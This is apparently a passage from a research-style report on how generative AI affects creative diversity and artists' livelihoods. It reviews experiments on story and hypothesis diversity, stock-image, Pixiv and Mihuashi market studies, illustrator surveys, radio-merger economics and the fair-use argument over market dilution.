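An experiment needs at least three groups to separate the effect of AI from the effect of everyone using the same AI. People in the first group work without AI, those in the second all use the same tool, and those in the third use tools that differ from person to person. The studies by Wan and Kalman and by Nguyen and colleagues come closest to this design, but both used text.

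Wan and Kalman repeated the short-story experiment but varied the source of ideas. They wrote ten personas for a language model, each with its own culture, interests and way of thinking, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who liked comedy and technology. Each persona produced 30 plots. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83, compared with 87 for plots from the same persona and 91 for plots from the original single prompt. Stories that people wrote with the personas' plots were as diverse as those people wrote alone, and there were signs of greater diversity when writers received just one plot.

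The single-prompt plots came from GPT-4 and the personas' plots from the newer GPT-4o, so the change of model may explain some of the gap between 91 and 83. The change does not affect the comparison between the people who received plots and those who worked alone. The stories from the group with varied plots did not converge, so using AI does not always make stories alike.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose formula for diversity at different levels of adoption came up earlier, ran a larger study with eight tasks. Four asked for a creative scientific hypothesis and four for a very short story, and they collected 50 answers to each task under each of 11 arrangements. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars, that a cloud is drifting past, or that aliens are draining the stars' energy.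 Three answers from the AI all gave a drifting mass of dark matter as the cause, and two of them described it as alive.

When everyone used the same model, diversity fell most if people copied its answer. Copying also improved quality most and took the least effort, so individuals have an incentive to work in the way that most reduces the group's diversity. Diversity fell less when the AI drafted the text and the person finished it, or the reverse. Of these ways of using the AI, diversity was highest when it only supplied ideas and the person did the writing. The group's hypotheses were then more diverse than those of people working alone, while its stories were slightly less diverse.

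The researchers then replaced the single model with a mixture of five models from different developers, which answered as many different personas. This raised diversity in most arrangements. Because the models and personas changed together, we cannot tell how much of the increase came from using five suppliers. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which different language models gave similar answers, which suggests that adding suppliers alone would raise diversity less.

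On this evidence, text loses variety mostly because people receive similar suggestions and leave them largely unchanged, so using AI need not reduce variety. Preventing the loss may not require more suppliers, since Wan and Kalman matched human diversity using one company's model with ten different instructions.

The visual studies are much less conclusive because none of them has all three groups. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues compared people working with and without AI, but used only one generator. Zhou and Lee compared adopters with other artists, but did not separate adopters who used the same model from those who used different ones. Eisenmann and colleagues gave everyone the same model. An experiment could settle this by giving several hundred people the same briefs and having a third draw unaided, a third use the same generator and a third each use one of five generators. Until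 someone runs it, it is reasonable to guess that the results for text also apply to pictures. The fall in visual novelty that Zhou and Lee measured is consistent with that guess.

### Tools that keep work varied

If similar suggestions are the problem, the best-supported remedy is for developers to give different users different suggestions, as both text experiments did. An image app could do this without adding a supplier, by having its model answer a vague request differently for each person. Developers could also leave the final step to the user. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, work that a person finished was generally more diverse than work that the AI finished. However, people who want a picture quickly may not welcome the extra effort.

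Boussioux and colleagues suggest that a tool should start by offering several designs of clearly different kinds instead of one. They cite earlier research in which designers who developed several ideas side by side produced more varied results. Before it begins, a tool could also ask for a colour palette, a reference picture or a description of what to avoid. Users have time for this, since the recorded students spent 61 per cent of the AI's generation time just waiting.

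Users can't see how their work compares with other people's, and only the platform can show them. Boussioux and colleagues propose a message showing users how many similar layouts others made that week. For a restaurant, the most useful comparison might be with other restaurants nearby, because its customers also see their sites.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues recommend rough, abstract or unfinished images for people who use generators to find ideas, because earlier research found that such images lead designers to copy less. They also suggest that the software help people write prompts that go beyond the words of the brief. Today's popular generators instead mostly return a polished picture of whatever the user typed.

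Researchers have tested varied suggestions and finer human control with text, but not the proposals for visual tools, which companies may have little reason to adopt. Boussioux and colleagues cite studies of car design in which people preferred typical designs at first and unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. Someone judging a generated picture usually sees it once, for a few seconds. A company that tunes its model on such judgements will tend to favour familiar designs, and an app that offers unusual ones could lose users to a rival that doesn't.

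## What generated images have done to artists' sales and output

The fourth premise is mostly about illustrators and photographers who don't use AI and lose work to generated images, some of whom then leave the field. The experiments on writing and design, by contrast, followed people who use AI. Crowding out is a fall in human-made output or sales caused by competition with generated images. Market expansion is a rise in total output or sales, with human-made and generated images combined.

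Generated images can expand a market and crowd out artists at the same time. Suppose a shop sells 100 hand-drawn posters a month, starts stocking generated ones, and then sells 80 hand-drawn and 70 generated posters. Total sales have grown by half, but the illustrators have lost a fifth of theirs. If the shop had kept selling 100 hand-drawn posters and added 50 generated ones, total sales would have grown by the same amount with no crowding out. A rise in total sales therefore doesn't show whether artists lost sales.

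### Comparing two groups over time

Artists' sales can fall for many reasons besides AI, such as a weak advertising market or the time of year. Economists try to remove these other causes with a method known as difference-in-differences. They take a group that faces competition from AI and a similar group that doesn't, and compare how much each one changed:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

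Suppose an agency's weekly sales of animal pictures fall from 100 to 70 after AI images arrive. Its sales of celebrity portraits, where it doesn't accept AI images, fall from 100 to 90. Something other than AI caused that drop of 10, and presumably reduced animal sales by 10 too. The estimated effect of AI on animal pictures is then −30 − (−10) = −20 sales a week.

The method assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers check whether the groups moved together beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven. The method also assumes that AI doesn't affect the comparison group. If animal photographers switch to portraits, portrait sales may rise and the method will overstate the damage. If AI reduces portrait sales too, the method will understate it.

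### A stock-image site opens to AI

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, applied this method to one of the largest sites for stock images, which businesses, bloggers and journalists license. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. For copyright reasons, the site did not allow AI images featuring real brands. AI images could therefore appear in searches for "tennis ball" but mostly not in searches for "Starbucks".

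The researchers collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists under 1,841 keywords. They treated each keyword as a small market and used the 395 brand keywords as the comparison group. The site charges the same price for every image, so sellers of AI images could not undercut other sellers and competed by uploading more pictures. The labels identifying AI images are fairly trustworthy, because sellers who hide their use of AI can lose their accounts and every image in them.

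Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, reports revised estimates from the same policy change. The table compares them with the 2025 estimates, converted here from logarithms to percentages.

| Change relative to brand keywords | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all kinds | +119% | +136% |
| New images, human-made | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists, all | +89% | +47% |
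| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all kinds | +48% | +82% |
| Sales, human-made | −32% | −28% |

Every change has the same direction in both versions, but the newer figures are preferable. They show that the market grew while human-made images were crowded out. For every 100 sales before the change, there were about 182 afterwards, about 72 of them human-made. These numbers are rough because the percentages are averages over many small markets and do not add up exactly.

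Of every 100 artists who worked without AI, about 71 remained, and their combined sales were 72 per cent of the former total. Average sales per remaining artist therefore hardly changed. Total uploads fell only to 85 per cent of their former number, so each remaining artist was uploading about a fifth more images on average to sell as much as before. Some of the missing 29 may still have been on the site, selling AI images instead.

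Goldberg infers that the artists who left were the weaker ones, because the quality of human-made images rose by 2 per cent. In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a program trained on sales from before the policy to predict from a picture's embedding whether it would sell. Given one picture that sold and one that did not, the program picks the one that sold about 72 per cent of the time. A picture scores well if it resembles what buyers used to choose, so this measure could rise even if originality fell.

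Some artists left before they faced any competition from generated images on the site. In the six months between the announcement and the start of the policy, the number of artists uploading human-made images fell by about 16 per cent relative to the brand keywords. On a contributors' forum, one seller asked "how can we compete?" with people who can easily generate a hundred images. Part of the measured crowding out may therefore come from protest or discouragement, and a different policy might have kept the artists who left for those reasons.

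### How firm the stock-image figures are

The fall in sales of human-made images is better established than the rise in total sales. In the 2025 study, Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when, and they assumed any sale came in the first month. When they instead spread sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the rise in total sales shrank from 48 to 13 per cent, while the fall in human-made sales stayed at about a third. Unless the revised study has better sales data, its 82 per cent figure deserves some caution.

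The size of the estimated fall also depends on the comparison group. Before the policy, 82 per cent of new images under brand keywords sold, against 24 per cent under the others, so the two groups serve quite different demand. Goldberg and Lam's main estimate is that human-made production fell by 20 per cent. The estimated fall was 13 per cent when they gave more weight to brand keywords whose pictures looked least like those in the open markets, and 30 per cent when they paired keywords with similar numbers of images, sales and artists.

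Sales growth on one site may come at the expense of sales elsewhere. If a magazine licenses an AI image for about a dollar instead of commissioning an illustrator, the study counts the sale as market expansion, even though the illustrator loses the commission. Conversely, the site's sales would fall if businesses made their own pictures in ChatGPT and stopped buying stock images.

Human-made uploads and sales fell most in popular subjects. In the 2025 estimates, uploads fell by about 25 per cent under the larger keywords and 13 per cent under the smaller ones, while sales fell by about 38 and 23 per cent respectively. The paper's summary nevertheless calls niche markets "particularly at risk". This has some support, because generated images grew fastest in those markets and the chance that any one new human-made image would sell fell more there than in larger ones. The number of artists uploading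 human-made images fell slightly less under keywords that mostly show people, by about 20 per cent compared with 24 per cent under others, perhaps because the site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable.

Sales of human-made images also became concentrated among fewer sellers. The Herfindahl index for these sales, counted by artist, averaged about 0.14 and rose by about 0.05, which is like going from seven equal sellers per keyword to five. The index barely changed when sellers of AI images were included. It measures concentration among sellers, and the study did not record which generators they used.

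### From more variety to a crowded corner

The two versions differ most on variety. The introduction to the 2025 paper reports that AI images increased variety by 28 to 35 per cent, depending on the measure, but the paper's detailed estimates are much smaller. Its measure of variety rose by 0.005 from an average of 0.081, or about 6 per cent, and fell by about 4 per cent for human-made images alone. In the 2026 version, Goldberg instead finds that AI images are "heavily concentrated" in a small part of the range and that human artists have moved into niches.

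Much of the disagreement probably comes from how variety is measured. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam found the centre of each keyword's market by averaging the embeddings of all its pictures from before the policy. They defined variety as the spread of new pictures' distances from that centre. Suppose 100 human-made pictures are all different but all lie at a distance of 1 from the centre. The spread is 0. If 100 nearly identical AI pictures are then added at a distance of 2, the spread rises to 0.5, which is more variety by this measure. But the chance that two pictures drawn at random are different falls from 99 to 75 per cent.

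The 2025 paper already contained signs of this. In the researchers' maps of a few keywords, the AI images mostly fell, in large numbers, in areas that earlier pictures had not covered. Generated images can thus be new to a market and still resemble one another, just as the adopters on the art platform reached new subjects while their average work became less novel.

The retreat into niches may offset some of the loss of diversity. In the formula for a population with a share x of AI images, two human-made works differed by 0.5, two AI works by 0.3, and an AI work and a human one by 0.6. If 60 per cent of new images are AI, collective diversity is

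0.4² × 0.5 + 0.6² × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.476,

compared with 0.5 before AI. Suppose artists then move away from the crowded subjects and from one another, so that two human works differ by 0.55 and a human work differs from an AI one by 0.65. Diversity rises to 0.508, slightly above where it began. The values are invented, but they show how much could depend on the artists who stay. If more of them left, the same formula would give a lower figure.

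### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Kim and colleagues, who found the 10.1 per cent fall in uploads on Pixiv, compared illustrators with comic artists because comic characters must look the same from panel to panel. NovelAI's generator could not reliably do that at its launch in October 2022. A month later, AI images made up about 22 per cent of new illustrations but only 4 per cent of new comics. The data cover the whole site from April 2021 to March 2023, including about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch.

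Fewer than 0.5 per cent of these established artists switched to AI, and newcomers made nearly 90 per cent of the AI images. Newcomers who used AI for illustration each uploaded about 15 works a month, compared with about 1.6 for an established illustrator. On average, each illustrator uploaded roughly two fewer works a year, a small drop in absolute terms.

Illustrators who usually linked to a shop or a paid subscription cut their uploads by 14.3 per cent, and the others by 9.4 per cent. The busiest 1 per cent of illustrators, who had posted more than about a dozen works a month, cut theirs by about 15 per cent. The least active half posted about 7 per cent more, perhaps because some of them used AI for first sketches, though Kim and colleagues call this speculative. Earlier studies found declines of 21 to 38 per cent, but they probably overstate the loss among artists in general because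 they followed prominent artists. The larger figures for commercial artists may be the relevant ones for judging the effect on artists' livelihoods.

One likely reason for the decline is a loss of attention. Pixiv records the date of every bookmark, which users add to save a picture. After the launch, the monthly number of new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28 to 32 per cent relative to comics. Artists on Pixiv turn attention into income by selling subscriptions, commissions and books, so the fall could make posting less worthwhile. The two categories had already begun to diverge in the two months before the launch, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Kim and colleagues attribute the August gap to an unusually large comics fair.

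To test whether AI images caused the loss directly, the researchers compared franchises such as Pokémon and the video game Genshin Impact. For each one, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Bookmarks fell much more in franchises where this ratio was higher. Uploads also fell more there, but the link was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

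Artists moved away from crowded subjects, as they did on the stock-image site. The 15 per cent of illustrators whose usual tags were most popular with AI users had put those tags on about a fifth of their work. After the launch, that share fell by about two percentage points. Illustrators in the most crowded franchises also began to draw characters from more franchises, though on average they still covered little more than one a month. These changes are modest, and the data end after six months, before Pixiv restricted mass uploads of AI images in May 2023.

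About a fifth of the comic artists in the comparison group also posted many illustrations, so AI competition may have hurt them too. The true effect on illustrators could then be larger than 10 per cent. Comics may also be less sheltered from AI competition now than in 2022, because businesses can train open models to keep a character consistent.

### A platform where commissions rose

The same generator seems to have had a very different effect in China. Days after NovelAI launched its image service, hackers stole the model and published it, so anyone could run it for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, treated the leak as a natural experiment. They studied Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers post jobs with a price range and artists apply for them. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-length standing drawings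 of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they considered too elaborate for the generator.

Zhang and colleagues report that prices fell by 64 per cent, orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue rose by 56 per cent. These three numbers can't all be right. A price 64 per cent lower, multiplied by 121 per cent more orders, would reduce revenue by a fifth. The explanation is that the researchers estimated changes in logarithms and read the results as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A logarithmic change of b multiplies a quantity by eᵇ, so the corrected figures are

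price: e^−0.643 ≈ 0.53, orders: e^1.21 ≈ 3.35, revenue: e^0.567 ≈ 1.76.

Prices therefore fell by about 47 per cent, while orders rose by about 235 per cent and revenue by about 76 per cent. The paper's qualitative result still holds, but the growth is larger than the paper reports.

The growth came mostly from people ordering pictures for personal use. Commercial orders changed much less, and their prices were about 9 per cent lower. Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 per cent of the orders that followed it, so newcomers with AI did not take over the site. But established artists could also have used the leaked model, and the study has no record of who did. The 97 per cent figure is therefore a good sign for established sellers but weak evidence about work done without AI.

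Artists may also have earned less per hour even though their revenue rose. They made 3.35 times as many drawings for 1.76 times the revenue, or about half as much per drawing. Their hourly pay fell by about half if each drawing took as long as before, but rose if AI cut the time per drawing by more than half. Data on hours worked would be needed to tell which happened.

Another serious weakness of the study is that it compares one category with just one other over 63 weeks. Anything else that affected *tachie* or wallpapers that winter, such as a popular new game, would be counted as an effect of AI. The paper's very small margins of error do not reflect this risk. Its prices are also the lower ends of the ranges that customers posted, and on average only about a third of the orders in these categories were completed. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that artists should "embrace generative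 AI" goes further than this evidence supports, although the evidence does show that cheap images can increase demand for custom work.

The Pixiv and Mihuashi results may be compatible. Pixiv is mainly a gallery where artists compete for attention, and a large number of new pictures leaves less attention for each one. On Mihuashi, customers hire an artist to draw a particular character, revise the drawing and answer messages. A generator may do some of that work without replacing the artist. Kim and colleagues also studied artists who did not use AI, while Zhang and colleagues counted all artists' orders.

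### Cheap images or few suppliers

All three studies measure the effects of cheap generated images, but none of them varies the number of suppliers. The stock-image site began accepting images from every generator at once. Kim and colleagues compared artists who faced many AI images with artists who faced few, and their measure of crowding counts images from any model. The Chinese leak comes closest to a change in control, because one company's paid service became free for everyone and the company could no longer set a price. But the leak also gave most people in China access to a good anime generator at the same time, so the effect of the tool can't be separated from the effect of the company losing control.

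Pixiv's tags would allow a partial test of whether concentration in one image generator affects human artists. By July 2025, about 360,000 posts carried a NovelAI tag, compared with roughly 12,000 for Midjourney and 11,000 for DALL·E. A researcher could compare franchises that received similar numbers of AI images, some almost entirely from NovelAI and others from a mixture of tools, and see where human artists lost more bookmarks. The test would be only partial because artists don't always name their tools and the mixed franchises might differ in other ways.

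Artists might not do better with more suppliers. The stock-image results suggest that human artists can still find a market partly because generated pictures tend to look alike. A wider choice of generators with different strengths could fill more of the niches those artists have moved into, so visual diversity might rise while artists lost more work. The second and fourth premises can therefore conflict, because a narrow generator is worse for variety but possibly easier for artists to avoid.

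### Employment and earnings

Data on wages and jobs cover more of artists' working lives than data from any single platform. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) compared artistic occupations before and after late 2022 according to how many of their tasks AI could help with. It used employers' payroll records, household surveys that also include freelancers, and a survey that followed the same workers over time.

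Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall noticeably relative to the less exposed, and some estimates were slightly positive. Employment results were mixed, with some suggesting weaker growth in exposed occupations, but the uncertainty was large. Working hours changed more clearly than pay. Makridis interprets this as a reorganisation of work, with more drafts and more coordination, and warns that losses could still come later through hiring and contracts.

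This study is good evidence that artists as a group had no early collapse in earnings, but it is a weak test of how image generators affected illustrators. Its measure of exposure comes from a study of language models, so it ranks occupations by how much a system like ChatGPT could help with their tasks in 2022 and 2023. Writers may rank high on such a measure even if image generators threaten painters more. Averages for whole occupations can also hide artists who lost commissions and made up the income by teaching.

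Artists' own use of AI is consistent with the view that it is reorganising their work. The working paper *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) found that artists use AI mostly to generate ideas and for supporting tasks. A Gallup analysis likewise found that they use it mainly in the early stages of a project. None of this work distinguishes artists whose clients rely on one company's generator from those whose clients use several.

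### What artists report

Surveys of illustrators show much worse effects. In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, published a survey of 549 UK illustrators. Of these, 46 per cent had lost work because a client chose AI, and more than half had seen their income fall (Corrêa de Brito, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, 2026). The share who had lost work was below 40 per cent in 2025, according to a report on the same survey in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*, 2026). Illustrators also described smaller budgets and changing briefs (Ocula, *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators*, 2026).

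The respondents are probably not typical of British illustrators. These figures appear to come from the Association of Illustrators' questionnaire *AI and the Future of Illustration*. The association invited people openly to take part, asked them to pass the questionnaire on and told them it would use the answers in campaigning. It also invited replies from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but those who had lost work had more reason to reply. An illustrator may also not know why a client stopped getting in touch.

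The rise since 2025 is also hard to interpret. Respondents were asked whether they had ever lost work to AI, and a person's answer can change from no to yes but not back. The share answering yes would therefore tend to grow even in a year when fewer clients switched to AI. Losing one small job also counts the same as losing most of a year's income.

PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports a survey by the Association of Photographers, another British body, to which about 600 of its 3,000 members replied. Although 58 per cent had lost work to AI and commissions were falling, respondents' income had risen by 10 per cent in a year. Perhaps the remaining jobs paid better, or photographers whose businesses had failed were no longer members. The survey doesn't show which. Its results are still a reason not to estimate lost income from the figure "46 per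 cent have lost work".

Generated images have also harmed some artists by changing the kind of work they get. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) describes a short film that draws on a survey of more than 2,000 American arts graduates. One artist in the film had a client who wanted an AI-generated picture redone in her own style. Another raised doubts about the technology and was told to "get over it". An artist given a commission like the first may not appear in any count of lost work, but software has already made many of the decisions she used to make.

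### Paying people to repaint AI images

TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*, from December 2026, describes people who make a picture, a piece of music or a design with AI and then pay a professional to recreate it. One company, Art & See, turns AI images into physical artworks. Some customers already like the AI version but want a person to be involved in making the final piece.

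Nobody has published the size of the trade in hand-painted versions of generated images, so it can't be compared with the losses on stock-image sites. The trade suggests that some buyers value human work for reasons other than how the picture looks, which would give artists a market that better generators can't easily take away. It does less for variety. If a customer asks ChatGPT for a lake at dusk and has an artist paint the result, the artist is paid and the brushwork is new, but the viewpoint, light and composition are still the model's defaults.

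## Market power, prices and payment for training images

None of the studies of artists' sales varied the number of suppliers of image generators, so the best guides to the effect of concentration itself are economic theory and the history of other media, especially radio. Mid-century American radio stations were free to listeners, so they competed for attention instead of on price, much as free image apps do.

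### Rival stations and a single owner

The economist Peter Steiner argued in 1952, in *Program Patterns and the Workability of Competition in Radio Broadcasting*, that a monopolist could offer more variety than competing stations. Suppose a town has two stations, 80 listeners who want programme A and 15 who want programme B. If rivals own the stations, both play A and get 40 listeners each, because a station that switched to B would get only 15. The listeners who want B are left without a programme. A single owner of both stations would gain no listeners by playing A on both, so it would play A on one and B on the other and reach all 95.

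Rival stations produce the same variety only once there are six of them. Five stations all play A and get 16 listeners each, more than the 15 that B would bring. A sixth would get 13.3 listeners with A and 15 with B, so it plays B.

The monopolist's advantage disappears if listeners accept whatever is on. Suppose the 15 would listen to A when nobody offers B. The owner then reaches all 95 with one station and can save the cost of the other. Competing stations would still eventually offer B, but only once there were seven of them. A single owner is therefore good for variety if dissatisfied listeners switch off, but bad for it if they put up with the majority's programme. The third premise, that users of image generators accept the defaults, matters for the same reason.

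### The cost of one more variety

A more general theory came in 1977 from Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, who treated the problem as one of quantity versus diversity. Every new product has a set-up cost, so making fewer products in larger quantities saves resources but leaves people with less variety. In the main version of their model, the value that buyers get from a group of n products is

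V = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where xᵢ is the amount of product i and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The closer ρ is to 1, the more easily one product replaces another. One unit spread evenly over n products has a value of n^((1−ρ)/ρ). If ρ is 0.8, four varieties are worth 1.41 times as much as the same quantity of one variety, and if ρ is 0.5 they are worth four times as much.

Each firm in the model charges c/ρ, where c is the cost of making one more unit, and new firms enter until profits fall to zero. Dixit and Stiglitz found that this market supplies the same number of products as a planner would choose if every firm had to cover its costs. A planner who could subsidise set-up costs would choose more products. Dixit and Stiglitz also found that, under other assumptions about demand, the market could supply too many products or too few. Michael Spence had published very similar results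 in 1976.

A market can offer too few products or too many. A firm can rarely charge buyers everything a new product is worth to them, so it may not launch one that would justify its cost. But a new product also takes some of its sales from existing ones, so a firm may launch one that adds little. Mankiw and Whinston showed in *Free entry and social inefficiency* that this second effect tends to attract too many firms when their products are very similar.

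### When radio stations merged

In 1996 the US Congress let companies own more radio stations in the same town, with the largest increases in the largest markets. Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared 243 local markets in 1993 and 1997 and measured variety by the number of programme formats on the air, such as country, classical and top 40. The average Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, rose from about 0.13 to 0.21.

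| Stations received in 1993 | Markets | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 55 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | 149 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | 39 | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

The radio markets that lost the most owners gained the fewest stations and the most formats. Berry and Waldfogel estimated that for each owner a market lost, it gained about 0.3 fewer stations and 0.15 more formats. The result for stations held up in every check. The result for formats was weaker and was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for pre-1993 trends, but none of their preferred estimates showed a significant fall in variety.

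Owners seem to have varied their stations' formats, but only slightly. Two stations in the same town had similar but not identical formats 28 per cent of the time if they shared an owner, compared with 18 per cent if they did not. An owner might choose similar formats to save costs, or to fill gaps that a new competitor could otherwise use. Berry and Waldfogel favour the second explanation, partly because this clustering was greater in larger markets, where newcomers can survive in smaller gaps.

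Counting formats probably overstates the gain in variety. Of the 30 most played songs on "rock" stations, 14 were also among the top 30 on "alternative" stations. Sweeting later found, in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, that companies that bought music stations made them more different from each other. But the merged stations became more like their competitors' stations, so overall variety did not increase. Radio therefore provides only modest evidence that mergers increase variety, and no good evidence that they reduce it.

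### A generator can play every programme

A radio station can play only one program at a time, but an image generator can draw a sunset for one person and fog for the next. Once a company has paid to train the model, producing a second style costs almost nothing. A single supplier could therefore serve minority tastes cheaply, and so could each of ten rivals. Steiner's explanation for why rivals duplicate each other doesn't apply when users specify what they want.

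A single owner of image models has little reason to vary its pictures if the minority who would prefer something else accept the usual golden sunset. If they don't accept it, a single owner would probably offer more variety than competing firms. It has no rival to duplicate, whereas rivals that tune their models to the same average ratings will probably all supply the same sunset.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a theoretical market in which platforms, such as design apps, each choose one model from a shared pool, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. In one example with two platforms and two equally large groups of users, the first model scores 0.90 with group one and 0.35 with group two, while the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms pick different models, so group one uses the first, group two uses the second, and the average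 score is 0.85.

If a third model that scores 0.91 with group one and 0.77 with group two is then added to the pool, both platforms choose it, and the average score falls to 0.84. The platform serving group one switches because 0.91 beats 0.90. The other platform then earns more by sharing all the users than by keeping only group two, so it switches too, and group two loses the model it preferred. The loss is small, and the example proves only that a larger pool of models can reduce choice. Wei and colleagues also show that platforms can converge when one group is large. If the best model's lead with the majority is as big as any difference between the models among other users, a two-thirds majority is enough for platforms to converge.

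Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, looks instead at competition among the people who use the tools. Two users ask the same generator for a picture to sell. Type 1 is worth 3 to whoever is alone in offering it, type 2 is worth 2, and two sellers of the same type split its value. If both always choose type 1, each earns 1.5 and nobody supplies type 2. Let p be the chance that the other user picks type 1. Choosing type 1 then earns 3(1 − p/2) on average, and choosing type 2 earns 1 + p. The two are equal at

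p = 0.8,

so in equilibrium each user picks type 1 four times out of five, and their pictures differ 32 per cent of the time. The choice that would serve the most demand is p = 0.6, which makes them differ 48 per cent of the time. Competition adds variety, but less than would be best overall, because a user who chooses type 1 ignores the cost to the other user. Raghavan proves that this pattern holds generally, and that more competitors lead to more variety.

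Raghavan also tested the idea with four open image models. Simulated sellers generated pictures from written descriptions of real app icons, and the seller whose picture came closest to the real icon won the customer. CogView4 came closest on average, but it didn't take the whole market. As the number of sellers grew from 2 to 20, they spread over more models and their pictures became more varied. The sellers could change their model but not their prompt, so the test shows the value of having several models but doesn't measure how much variety clever prompting could add to a single model.

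Raghavan concludes that homogenisation is unlikely to last in competitive markets. That is plausible for advertisers and app designers, who lose customers if their pictures look like everyone else's, but less so for people who make pictures for friends. Raghavan's model covers only markets where similarity is a disadvantage, and in the Ghibli craze resemblance was the attraction. Sellers also need to know what others are making to avoid similarity, and the students whose AI-built websites looked alike couldn't see one another's work.

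### Power over users

Besides controlling variety, a dominant company can raise its price, limit free use, refuse certain requests or replace a model that people rely on. Rivals weaken these powers if users can switch. Developers can do so easily, but most people using ChatGPT have little reason to. Free open-weight models also limit what anyone can charge for pictures of similar quality.

Concentration widens the reach of each company's content rules. OpenAI's rule on living artists and studio styles covered hundreds of millions of pictures within days. If fifty companies had shared the market equally, one company's rule would have covered 2 per cent of images. Concentration can sometimes help artists, because they can press two or three large companies to refuse imitations of their work, whereas nobody can impose such a refusal on thousands of private copies of an open model.

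The withdrawal of a model matters most to people who need consistent images. A comic artist who draws a recurring character with a closed model could lose the character's look when the company replaces the model. An artist who has downloaded a model's weights avoids this risk.

### Who sets the terms for training images

Developers need billions of pictures but rarely need any particular one. If one illustrator refuses permission, the model barely changes, so the illustrator has almost no bargaining power even when many developers are buying, and even less when only a few are. If a developer paid $100 million for 5 billion images, an illustrator with 500 pictures would receive $10, or 2 cents per picture. In a February 2025 report for the US Copyright Office, economists called this the "penny problem", according to the law firm AGG's summary, *Key Takeaways From the Copyright Office's Report*.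 Processing such a payment can cost more than the payment itself.

Most of the money known to be paid for training images goes through owners of large collections. In 2023 Shutterstock, which sells stock pictures, agreed to supply OpenAI with training data for six years. Chaimanowong (2026) explains in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that Shutterstock's Contributor Fund passes part of its licensing revenue on to photographers and illustrators in proportion to how much they supplied. Under this system, contributors can earn more by uploading thousands of generated images unless the company can detect them. Companies could instead pay according to how much each work influenced the model's output, but Chaimanowong notes that the methods for measuring influence are expensive and that researchers disagree about whether they work for large models.

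Deals for written material are better documented. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) lists OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, as well as reported offers of $1 million to $5 million a year for news articles. Individual writers and illustrators have nothing comparable to sell.

Sellers of pictures could try to match the developers' size by merging. In January 2025 Getty Images and Shutterstock announced a merger that valued the combined company at about $3.7 billion, including debt. US competition authorities cleared it, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority required the sale of Shutterstock's news-picture business (Dina, 2026, *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*). Getty's board decided on 30 June 2026 to abandon the deal. The companies had earlier offered to make that sale (Law360, *Getty Abandons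 Shutterstock Buy Amid Spinoff Mandate*). By July the two companies' combined stock market value was less than $800 million (杨, 2026, *Getty Images 与 Shutterstock 合并计划告吹*). That figure excludes debt, so the fall from $3.7 billion is smaller than it looks.

The regulator's objection concerned news pictures. For training images, a merger could have helped artists by letting one large seller charge developers more. But it would also have left photographers with one fewer major agency to sell through, and the merged company could have kept a larger share of the money.

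### Market dilution

US law lets people use copyrighted works without permission if the use is fair, which courts decide by weighing four factors. The fourth is the effect of the use on the market for the original work. Traditionally, the clearest harm has come from copies that replace the original, such as a pirated print that someone buys instead of the real one. Under the market dilution argument, a generator can also harm the market for a photographer's pictures of lakes by flooding it with other pictures of lakes, even if none of them copies a protected photograph.

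In May 2025 the Copyright Office endorsed the argument in a pre-publication report on AI training, though it acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. It reasoned that the law refers to any effect on the market, and that the speed and scale of AI output threaten works of the same kind as those in the training data.

Two federal judges in California disagreed about the argument the next month, in cases about books and language models. William Alsup, in a suit against Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce competing books. Vince Chhabria, in a suit against Meta, rejected that comparison and thought dilution could often defeat a fair-use defence. He still ruled for Meta because the authors in that case had offered no meaningful evidence that dilution had happened to them.

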